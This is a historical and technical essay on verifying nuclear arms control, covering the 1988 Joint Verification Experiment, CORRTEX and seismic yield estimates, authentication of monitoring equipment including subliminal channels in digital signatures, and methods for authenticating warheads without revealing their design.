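The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what seismometers could measure. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls expecting a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons and says the delegation was not prepared to agree to complex and strict monitoring.

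Under the treaty's original terms, each side would estimate the other's yields with its own seismometers. To make this easier, both promised to share the yields and other details of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Those figures would have let American seismologists correct for the rock at Semipalatinsk, but the exchange was due only on ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he preferred a complete ban, and the Reagan administration then objected that estimates of Soviet yields were too uncertain. The two sides exchanged data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

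US officials made the uncertainty in seismic estimates sound worse than it was. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. If seismic estimates are good to within a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, according to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988). The chance that two such explosions would both appear that small is 1 in 1,600. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a violator would run an equal risk of a 300-kiloton test appearing to exceed 600.

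### How CORRTEX works

From 1983, the Reagan administration pressed for an on-site method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. American testers had used crushable cables to measure their own explosions since the early 1960s, and CORRTEX was an improved version from the late 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos in 1988, told the Nuclear Museum that the laboratory's staff had developed it.

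The method uses measurements from the first few thousandths of a second after detonation. The device and the nearest rock turn into a bubble of very hot gas, which expands and drives a shock wave outward faster than sound travels through rock. Physicists call this the hydrodynamic phase because the pressure is high enough to make solid rock behave like a fluid. The larger the yield, the faster the shock wave moves. Farther out, it weakens into the seismic waves that distant stations record, which typically carry less than 5 percent of the explosion's energy.

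A CORRTEX measurement has five steps:

1. Drillers make a narrow second hole, the satellite hole, about ten meters from the hole that holds the device and slightly deeper.
2. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into the satellite hole and connect the top to a recorder on the surface.
3. The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 millionths of a second. Each pulse bounces off the far end and returns, and its travel time gives the length of the cable.
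4. The device explodes, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Pulses now bounce off the crushed point and return sooner, so the recorder can follow the cable as it shortens. It fixes the position of the crushed point to within about 5 centimeters.
5. Analysts convert each cable length into the shock wave's distance from the device and plot that distance against time.

If the cable hangs straight down, the conversion in the last step is Pythagoras's theorem:

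R = √(d² + (L₀ − L)²)

R is the radius of the shock wave, and d is the horizontal distance from the device to the cable. L₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the point where the shock wave first crushes it, and L is the length still intact. Analysts then look for the yield that best fits the curve of radius against time. The administration planned to use a rule called the Los Alamos formula, which Lamb gives as

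R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

with R in meters, the yield W in kilotons and the time t in milliseconds. One millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, the formula puts the shock wave 15.1 meters from the center. For a 100-kiloton explosion the distance is 14.1 meters. Only one meter separates a test at the treaty limit from one at two-thirds of it, so an error of a meter in the position of the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Crews had to survey both holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

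The formula also depends on the rock, because it relies on the shock wave traveling about equally far, for a short interval, in several kinds of rock, nearly all of them from the Nevada test site. Lamb notes that physicists did not fully understand why this happens, and that some other rocks behave quite differently. Analysts also have to pick the right part of the curve. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had a yield of 62 kilotons. Estimates based on 4.5 milliseconds of its cable data averaged 110 kilotons, while those based on a narrower window of 3.7 milliseconds averaged 60. Analysts knew which window to use because of earlier tests in similar rock, but they had no such experience in the Soviet Union.

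The container around the device can cause larger errors. American test canisters were up to 15 meters long, comparable to the distances CORRTEX measures. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes toward the other, and the apparent yield can change by a factor of three or four. An accurate measurement therefore needs rules on how the host country sets up its test.

Soviet testers used a similar method on their own explosions, with a row of switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another. They objected to CORRTEX mainly because a foreign cable might pick up other information as well. Viktor Mikhaylov, a weapons physicist who had started at Arzamas-16, led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. His memoir, *Ya Yastreb (I Am a "Hawk")* (Mikhaylov, 1993), reprints a June 1988 interview with the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, in which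 he said that a cable in the same hole as the device was very likely to expose sensitive information about the weapon. Putting the cable in a satellite hole reduced the risk but did not remove it, and the hole took three or four months to prepare for each test.

CORRTEX also cannot measure a secret test, because the inspector has to know the place and date months in advance. Lamb calculated that even under a treaty with a limit of 10 kilotons, the satellite hole would have to pass within about four meters of the device. Supporters of a complete ban suspected that these limitations were part of CORRTEX's appeal in Washington.

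### The rival error margins

With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, nearly all estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. Seismologists calibrate a test site by using local explosions of known yield to set the constants in the magnitude-yield formula.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometers outside the Soviet Union, P waves only | 2 | US State Department |
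| Best seismic methods from outside, test site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | Studies cited by Lamb |
| Best seismic methods, test site calibrated | 1.3 | Studies cited by Lamb |
| CORRTEX in a satellite hole, above 50 kilotons, in familiar rock | 1.3 | Reagan administration, August 1986 |

The administration compared the last row of the table with the first. Its figure for CORRTEX came from four trials in Nevada, and van der Vink and Paine complain that officials often left out the condition that the rock be familiar. CORRTEX required access to a test site, which would also have let seismologists calibrate their method.

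Averaging estimates from several kinds of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. When each method has a factor of 2, the combined factor is 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

Administration witnesses told Congress that CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement and seismology was not. Lamb rejected the distinction. Both methods infer the yield from ground motion, and both can have systematic errors. In its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked them for technical evidence, received none, and published a rebuke from its chairman with the hearing transcript.

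Mikhaylov had reached much the same view as the American critics. He told Krasnaya Zvezda that satellite-hole measurements were, at best, as accurate as seismology.

### Preparing the Joint Verification Experiment

Scientists from both countries met in Geneva in July 1986 to exchange data on the two methods. Formal negotiations opened there in November 1987. Senior specialists from the weapons laboratories came to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to try the methods side by side.

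Soviet specialists first visited the Nevada test site in January 1988. Photographs in the James Martin Center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the Soviet flag on a drill rig and a tour of a Los Alamos CORRTEX trailer. Troy Wade, the senior weapons official at the US Department of Energy, had flown to New York to escort the delegation. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), he recalls the delegation's leader, the diplomat Igor Palenykh, telling reporters in Las Vegas that the Soviets did not trust the United States and did not believe the measurements could be made.

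Drilling problems nearly ended the project. CORRTEX needed a perfectly straight satellite hole at Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet drillers, whose own equipment did not require one, warned that they could not make it. They tried anyway, but an American team found that the hole was crooked. The Americans then offered to bring a rig from Nevada. Wade expected the Soviet government to refuse, but it accepted. About five C-5 transport aircraft took the drilling equipment to Kazakhstan, with Soviet navigators on board. In July the US Air Force loaded another 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment. Wade remembered that the hole cost about $12 million, including the flights.

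The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May. It ran to 105 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, published just before the first test. Each country would fire one device with a yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. Each would measure both explosions with its own cables at the site and its own seismic networks far away. Technicians would place cables in both the satellite hole and the hole with the device, and the two governments accepted the reading from the device's hole as the standard for judging the rest. The experiment therefore judged seismology against a version of the cable method, with which it was competing.

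On June 28 each side also gave the other the yields and geological details of five earlier tests. Wade told the Los Angeles Times that the United States had never seen Soviet yields before. The exchange may have improved verification more than the two explosions did, since seismologists could use the figures to calibrate their formula for every later test.

### The two explosions

The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, was on August 17, 1988. The device was 2,020 feet underground, and the explosion was solely for the experiment. It cost $25 million, while ordinary Nevada tests cost between $10 million and $60 million. The 45 Soviet staff lived at the site's base camp, some of them since April, and the United States conducted six other nuclear tests while they were there. Americans needed an invitation to enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp. The one reported incident happened in Kazakhstan,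 where Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of rock and soil in the baggage of three Americans.

Neither government published a full set of results, but some figures reached the press. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that CORRTEX measured the yield of Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. TASS ran the story under a headline about an American "violation". The chief US negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit.

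The discrepancy was more embarrassing than scientifically significant. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX estimate was 11 to 16 percent too high, well within the claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3. The Soviet estimate was closer, but Soviet analysts had just received the yields of five earlier Nevada tests and may have known the planned yield beforehand.

The Semipalatinsk test followed on September 14. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström, two American seismologists, calculated its yield from surface waves and body waves, using calibration curves derived before the explosion. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a combined estimate of 113 kilotons, within the range the two governments had agreed. The US government refused to release the official yield, although the Soviet Union had given permission.

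Better evidence came from the Soviet journal Atomnaya Energiya, which published the yields of many past explosions in 1989. A group of seismometers in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones. Van der Vink and Paine plotted the strength of the crustal waves against the published yields, and all four points fell within a factor of 1.3, even though the signals were weak and the instruments were in another country. Four explosions are a small sample, and both writers favored tighter limits on testing. But their result agrees with estimates other experts had made before the experiment, and it supports contemporary reports that calibrated seismology was about as accurate as CORRTEX.

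The White House, however, said on the day of the second test that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The technical experts had not yet compared their data. They did so in Geneva that fall, and Mikhaylov remembered heated debates that sometimes lasted far into the night.

### The 1990 protocol

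The negotiators ended up adopting both methods. The new protocol to the *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1974) gave the verifying side rights that depended on the planned yield of a test:

| Planned yield | What the verifying side could do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the yield with cables or other sensors in a satellite hole, with seismometers at designated stations in the testing country, or with both |
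| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site to check the conditions of the test, unless it was already using the satellite-hole method on a test above 50 kilotons |

A country that fired only small tests could have avoided cable measurements, so the protocol also guaranteed a minimum number of them. In each of the first five years, if the testing side planned fewer than two explosions above 50 kilotons, the verifying side could use the satellite-hole method on two of that year's largest tests. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test a year.

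Several other rules dealt with known weaknesses in the measurements. The protocol defined standard test layouts, with barriers to restrict the flow of energy out of the canister. If the testing side wanted a different layout for a large test, the verifying side could demand a reference test, a second explosion in a standard layout for comparison. The testing side also needed special agreement before it fired more than 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic meters, about the size of the Mississippi cavity used for the Sterling test.

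The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 on September 25, 1990, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. It entered into force on December 11. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on October 24, and the new measurement rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force. The United States therefore had no announced Soviet or Russian test to measure under the new rules. American tests continued until 1992, so for a little over a year the rules mainly gave Moscow a right to measure tests in Nevada.

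### Contact between the designers

The experiment was the first chance for scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories to work together. Mikhaylov had spent years at remote test sites wondering how his American counterparts worked, and had never left the Soviet Union before 1987. When he told a security official that he wanted to see for himself, the official replied that Mikhaylov knew too much and belonged in Kolyma, a region known for its prison camps. In 1988 Mikhaylov lived at the Nevada test site for almost two months. He later said the main result of the experiment, ahead of any advance in monitoring, was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

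The contact also produced useful intelligence. Wade says both delegations included intelligence officers, and that the Americans had known little about the quality of Soviet weapons scientists. Meeting Mikhaylov and others persuaded them that "these guys are better than we thought they were". Some Nevada workers resented the visitors, whom they had spent their careers preparing to fight. Wade thought the two sides came to respect each other fairly quickly, helped by weekend trips and dinners at colleagues' homes.

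Evgeny Avrorin, who became scientific director of Chelyabinsk-70, also thought trust was the most important result, and credited it to the step-by-step routine of the work. He called the experiment the key to all later collaboration. Wade agreed that it made cooperation between the laboratories much easier after the Soviet Union collapsed. These are the memories of people proud of their work, but they come from both countries and match closely. The technical record also suggests some trust, because by 1990 the Soviet government had accepted foreign cables beside its weapons as a routine measure.

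The designers still supported testing after meeting the other side. On the day of the last Soviet explosion, Pravda published an article by Mikhaylov arguing that the country's test sites should not stay idle, and he reprinted it in his memoir three years later because he still thought it relevant. In its statement on Kearsarge (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House likewise said that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

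American and Russian officials celebrated the 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013. Neither government marked the 30th, according to the James Martin Center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Veterans at the former Chelyabinsk-70 wrote to Hecker, asking him to pass on their congratulations to the American participants and saying they hoped the cooperation would resume.

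## How can an inspector trust a sensor that sits on the other side's territory?

The teams that measured the two explosions of 1988 brought their own equipment and stayed with it. Verifying a ban on small tests would require seismometers to run for years inside the other country, usually unattended. The inspector would worry that the host had altered the instrument or replaced its data with a recording of a quiet day. The host would also have reason to worry, because a rival's weapons laboratory had built the sealed box and its satellite link, and it might be recording more than ground motion.

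Equipment authentication assures the inspector that a device works as stated and that nobody has altered it, while equipment certification assures the host that the device is safe and will not reveal secrets. *Trusting Hardware and Software in Disarmament Verification Equipment* (2019), a Sandia presentation, puts correct and complete data under authentication, and safety and information security under certification. For a seismic station, the inspector has to establish that all the readings arrive unaltered, and the host has to establish that the station sends nothing else.

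The United States has both inspected other countries and hosted foreign inspectors. *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) Program* (1997) describes how the US government examined equipment that foreign inspectors brought into the country under START and other agreements. The government checked whether each item complied with the treaty's rules, was safe to operate and posed no serious threat to national security.

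### Unattended seismic stations

A Sandia feasibility study from around 1960 concluded that unmanned stations like those the Berkner panel had proposed could run for four months without attention. Sandia then built the Unmanned Seismic Observatory, which ran unattended and could detect tampering, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's FACT Site*. Better satellite communications made its successor, the National Seismic Station, possible in 1978. Sandia deployed a test network in 1981 and 1982 to see how the equipment held up over time.

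Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the National Seismic Station, whose seismometers sat in a borehole and sent their readings to the inspector by satellite. The station needed about 150 watts, and two 2,000-liter propane tanks could power it for about a year.

Encryption would have protected the readings in transit. The station would scramble them with a secret key, and a host without the key could not produce a convincing fake. But the host could not read the real data either, so it would have to take the inspector's word that the data leaving the country described only ground motion.

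Sandia's engineers had the station send its readings in readable form, with a code attached to each second's data. The station calculated the code, a short number, from that data and a secret key. An inspector with the same key could repeat the calculation. If the host had changed a reading, the two numbers would almost certainly differ. *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems* (Johnson, 1989) reports that Sandia also chose authentication over encryption for other unattended equipment, so that data could travel "in the clear".

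Anyone who obtained the key could attach a valid code to false data, so the engineers put the authentication circuits deep in the borehole, near the seismometers, behind a shield that blocked attempts to probe for the key. The assembly would erase its keys if someone tried to raise it. The station also changed keys automatically and stored enough to last several years.

### Simmons's solution

Much of the theory came from Gustavus Simmons, who managed Sandia's applied mathematics department. According to WordDisk's *Gustavus Simmons*, he worked mainly on the command and control of nuclear weapons, which is meant to stop anyone who holds a weapon from using it without a genuine order. The mathematics for rejecting forged orders also helps an inspector reject forged sensor readings.

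In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) describes what he called message authentication without secrecy. Suppose a reading is 48 bits long, each a 0 or a 1. The station adds 16 zeros and scrambles all 64 bits together using a key. The inspector unscrambles the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. Adding more zeros would lower that chance.

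In the simplest version, the same key scrambles and unscrambles each message. The host cannot have that key in advance, because it could then forge readings, so the inspector hands over each key as soon as its message has been sent. The host can then unscramble the message and check that it contained only the agreed data, but any secret in it will already have left the country.

Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, removed the delay. The station scrambles its readings with a secret key, and a different key unscrambles them. The host receives the unscrambling key before the station starts up, so it can read every message before forwarding it. The host cannot work out the secret key from the unscrambling key, so it still cannot forge a reading. A digital signature gives the same assurance without scrambling the message. The device uses its secret key to calculate a signature from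 the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message.

Other countries might still not believe the data. If the United States produced signed readings of a Soviet test, the Soviet Union could reply that the Americans had built the station, kept a copy of its secret key and invented the readings. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, published in 1988, Simmons proposed chaining together two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party. With a Soviet system and an American one in the chain, neither country could forge readings, whether to invent a violation or to hide one, without the other's key. Each party would have to trust only the part it had supplied. A neutral government could be confident in the data because a forgery would require the two rivals to work together.

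Simmons called this a "complete technical solution" after nearly two decades of work. But the paper covered only data tampering and assumed that a working system to collect the data already existed. A valid signature is little help if the host has disturbed the seismometer or runs heavy machinery nearby to drown out a weak signal.

Public-key signatures also suit treaties with many members, because with a single secret key, every state able to check the data could also forge it. In 1992, Sandia engineers described a signing module for treaty equipment in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended signatures at all critical stations of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's network. By 1999, a station had to authenticate its data to be approved for the network, according to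 *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*.

### The subliminal channel

Simmons also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message. In 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons, *The history of subliminal channels*, 1998; retold in ScienceBlogs, *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, 2018). Trucks would move missiles and dummy loads between the silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit every silo. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-built module inside the unit would authenticate the report.

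The military contractor TRW had developed the scheme with the National Security Agency, the US code-making and code-breaking agency. Experts had already approved it when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviet module could hide the silo's identity in the authentication data, so the Soviet Union would know which silos to attack. Ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, since they can represent 1,024 numbers.

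The National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons gave cost as the reason. Some of the background may be wrong. A reader told ScienceBlogs that SALT II did not require the cut in Minuteman missiles that the story describes. The blog suggests Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile, but the flaw would be the same for either one.

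In Simmons's simplest example, the device has two secret keys, but the host believes it has only one. A message scrambled with either key unscrambles to the same reading, so the host sees nothing unusual. The inspector knows both keys and can tell which one the device used. One key means 0 and the other means 1, so each reading carries one hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Some signature methods have room for much longer messages. One is the method published by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. It uses a large prime number p, a base w and a secret key u. The public key is k = wᵘ (mod p), where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. To sign a reading m, the device does the following:

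1. It picks a random number r that has no common factor with p − 1.
2. It calculates x = wʳ (mod p).
3. It finds the number y for which m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).
4. It sends the reading m with the signature (x, y).

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that wᵐ and kˣ × xʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p. Simmons hid a message in the signature by using it in place of the random number r.

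For a small example, take p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3. The public key is then 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Suppose the true reading is 6 and the device wants to reveal that it is in silo 7. It uses r = 7, which gives x = 17 and y = 3. A device in silo 9 with the same reading would produce a different signature, but both signatures pass the host's check:

| Hidden number (r) | Reading | Signature (x, y) | 5⁶ (mod 23) | 10ˣ × xʸ (mod 23) |
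|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | (17, 3) | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | (11, 19) | 8 | 8 |

The inspector knows the secret key, u = 3, and can put it into the equation from step 3. For the silo 7 signature, this gives 6 = 51 + 3r (mod 22), whose only solution is r = 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. Simmons showed that such a signature can hide as much information as the message carries openly.

If the device encrypts the hidden message before using it as r, the result looks like any other random number, so the host cannot find the message by studying the signatures. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, suggested that a purist might see a subliminal channel as the only case in which a sender can be certain of escaping detection. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson also considers censors who alter every message slightly to destroy anything hidden in it. That would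 not work here, because altering a signature makes it invalid.

The host cannot ask to see r either, because it could then forge readings. In the silo 7 example, a host that knew r = 7 could solve 6 = 17u + 21 (mod 22) and find that u = 3. A better remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. Alternatively, both parties can contribute to the random number. With either remedy, a dishonest device could still send information by slightly varying the timing of its messages.

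According to an abstract posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), Simmons found a similar channel in the US government's later Digital Signature Algorithm, which derives from ElGamal's method. Sandia's 1992 treaty module used the federal standard based on that algorithm. A host would therefore have had good reason to ask how the module chose its random numbers, though the channel did not make the module unsafe for an inspector.

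### Enclosures, design reviews and random selection

Cryptography cannot show whether a device contains the right circuits, or whether someone has opened it since the last inspection. A tamper-indicating enclosure helps with the second problem because any attempt to get in leaves evidence. In the 1980s, Sandia engineers designed one for temperature and pressure sensors at closed chemical weapons plants. A current ran continuously through the sensors, and if it was interrupted, a backup set switched on. If the backup current also stopped, the inspector would assume tampering. Other detectors responded to tilting, shaking, radiation and unusual magnetic fields. The door had an alarm, with a light sensor in case the alarm failed.

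The engineers left out routine tests of the sensors themselves. A temperature sensor takes fairly long to test, and an intruder who knew the schedule could attack with heat or cold during the test. By 1989 the engineers had not tried the enclosure in the field. They planned to add a scale for weighing containers of chemical agent, but they already knew that the enclosure alone would not stop someone from taking the weight off the scale with a jack, without touching the electronics. Sandia National Laboratories considered adding a camera to watch the scale.

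Enclosures also make the host's problem harder, because the host has to accept a box that it cannot open. Usually, both parties study the design before anyone builds the device. They review the circuit drawings and all the software, and agree on how to test the finished product. *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand, 2015) advises keeping the hardware and software simple, since both sides need to be sure that the equipment does its monitoring job "and nothing else". The review works only if the experts on each side can spot a hidden function, and it doesn't show whether the finished device matches the drawings. To make it harder for someone to plant altered parts, a buyer can order ordinary commercial components without telling the supplier what they are for.

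Whoever handles the device last has a chance to alter it, so each side wants the final look. Random selection gives both of them some assurance:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for use, and one or more others to take home.
4. The inspector's engineers take the other copies apart and compare them with the design.

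The host is protected because the inspector never has private access to the copy in use, but tampering is risky for the host because it does not know in advance which copies the inspector will choose. Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes three apart. If the host secretly alters two, it has about a 13 percent chance of getting an altered copy into use undetected, and the inspector has a 53 percent chance of finding one. Altering more or fewer copies would not improve the host's odds.

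Those odds hold only if the inspector's engineers would recognize an alteration, which is hard if it consists of a few extra transistors in a chip. They also hold only if nobody tampers with the chosen copy later, so it still needs seals and an enclosure. Random selection doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design, because every copy has it.

Equipment authentication and certification remain research problems long after Simmons announced his solution for data. Benz and Tolk count about 30 years of work on them in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018). American specialists formed two groups to study these problems, in January 1999 and September 2000, and their attention turned to warhead dismantlement. A device that has measured a warhead may still hold secret data, so the host has a strong reason not to let the inspector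 take it home.

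## How can a warhead be confirmed without revealing its design?

Under a treaty that limited stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. Specialists call this warhead authentication. Ordinary radiation detectors could probably do it, but their readings would also reveal design secrets. Since the 1980s, the weapons laboratories have been looking for a way to authenticate warheads without revealing those secrets.

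### What radiation reveals

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are radioactive. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a good detector can identify the isotopes from a spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. Plutonium also emits neutrons, mostly from the isotope plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split on their own. In most warheads the plutonium is in the pit, the metal core that the chemical explosive compresses. Detectors can pick up its radiation from a few meters away, as American scientists confirmed in 1989 with a real warhead on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea.

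Weapons that contain only uranium are harder to detect. Moss, Byrd and colleagues at Los Alamos and Sandia warn in *Detection of Uranium-Based Nuclear Weapons Using Neutron-Induced Fission* that a host can often easily shield the radiation from these weapons. An inspector may have to fire neutrons at the object and count the extra neutrons released when uranium nuclei split.

The radiation also carries information about the design. The materials around the pit absorb some gamma-ray energies more than others, so the spectrum contains clues to their composition and thickness. The neutron count depends partly on the mass of plutonium, and an image made with neutrons would show the shape of the parts. A rival could use these details to judge how advanced a warhead is, and a country without nuclear weapons could use them to build one.

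The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this also bars them from showing warhead secrets to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States has released very little about its warhead designs. Yan and Glaser cite two declassified facts in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*: every American pit that contains plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, and 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one explosive device.

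### Neutron counts under the INF Treaty

The first treaty to use radiation measurements on warheads needed very little information from them. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. After long discussion, the Soviet side agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

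1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These became the benchmarks.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while the host watched.
3. If the reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile passed. If not, the host had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

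If the warheads all emitted similar numbers of neutrons, three would produce about three times the reading of one, well outside the 50 percent margin. A cheat could have tried to shield or remove two of the warheads, but would still have risked being caught by the random opening.

Sandia designed the detector. According to Dupree's *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, measuring neutrons with it was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the nuclear parts of the missiles. Both teams recorded the readings and kept a copy of the inspection report. The Soviet government could accept these measurements because a neutron count taken outside a canister reveals little about the design of the warhead inside.

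For the same reason, the count could not confirm that the warheads were real. Any neutron source of the right strength would have given the same reading. As Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, the inspectors only wanted to know how many warheads a canister held. Inspectors later used the detector under START I and New START to check that objects declared non-nuclear did not emit more neutrons than an agreed limit. No other radiation detector has been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and the three treaties that used this one have now ended.

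### The attribute method

An attribute is a measurable property that a warhead or its core should have. The two sides agree on several attributes and set a threshold for each, and an object passes if it meets every threshold. The main American and Russian project used three attributes: the object contains plutonium, it has less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and its total plutonium mass exceeds an agreed minimum. The ratio distinguishes weapons plutonium from the plutonium in ordinary spent reactor fuel, which contains a larger share of plutonium-240.

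Measuring the mass of plutonium takes two detectors. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits, it usually releases several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records neutrons that arrive almost together, and analysts use the counts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. A germanium detector measures the gamma-ray spectrum, which analysts use to determine what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. Dividing the mass of plutonium-240 by its share gives the total mass of plutonium. For example, one Russian test source was 6.6 percent plutonium-240. If the neutron measurement gives 231 grams of that isotope, the source contains 231 / 0.066 = 3,500 grams of plutonium. Other isotopes also emit some of the neutrons, so the full calculation includes a correction.

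The method's main advantage is that the thresholds are public. Nobody has to store a secret reference measurement, and inspectors can test the equipment on unclassified plutonium.

The method's main weakness is that objects other than warheads can pass. A host country could put a plain lump of weapons plutonium in a warhead's container and keep the warhead. It would have to give up the plutonium, so the trick would be useful only to a country with plenty to spare. The method also cannot identify a warhead's type. Narrower thresholds would make cheating harder, but Mayhew and colleagues note that narrowing them would also reveal more about the design.

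The inspector also does not know what lies between the plutonium and the detector. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) therefore compares techniques by how well they measure an object whose internal layout is partly unknown.

### The template method

A template is a recorded radiation measurement of an object that both sides accept as a genuine warhead of a particular type. Inspectors measure other objects of that type in the same way and check whether the results match, without needing to know what the numbers mean.

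Sandia built the best-known example, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. It uses a sodium iodide detector, which gives a much coarser spectrum than germanium. The system sorts gamma rays into 1,024 energy channels, combines these into just 16 bands, and compares the 16 totals with those in the template. The comparison uses a chi-squared test, a standard way to judge whether differences are larger than chance would produce. For two measurements of equal length, a simple version is

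χ² = Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / (xᵢ + tᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the count in band i for the object and tᵢ is the count for the template. If the object is identical to the one used to make the template, random variation adds about 1 per band, so the total should be around 16. If one band has 10,000 counts in the template and 11,000 in the object, that band alone adds about 48, and the object would fail. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly, so the two sides would have to agree on a wider tolerance.

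TRIS grew out of earlier equipment at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the plant has used that equipment since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in their containers. In trials there, TRIS reliably recognized different types of weapons and components. Three other systems also clearly distinguished types at Pantex, according to *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), a Sandia presentation to Chinese specialists. Distinguishing individual weapons of the same type was very difficult, but tags and seals can do that.

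Oak Ridge, a national laboratory in Tennessee that does not design weapons, built a system that could also use an outside neutron source, which makes it better suited to uranium. In a blind test, it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. But when Yan and Glaser reviewed the field, the system apparently had no way to keep its measurements secret.

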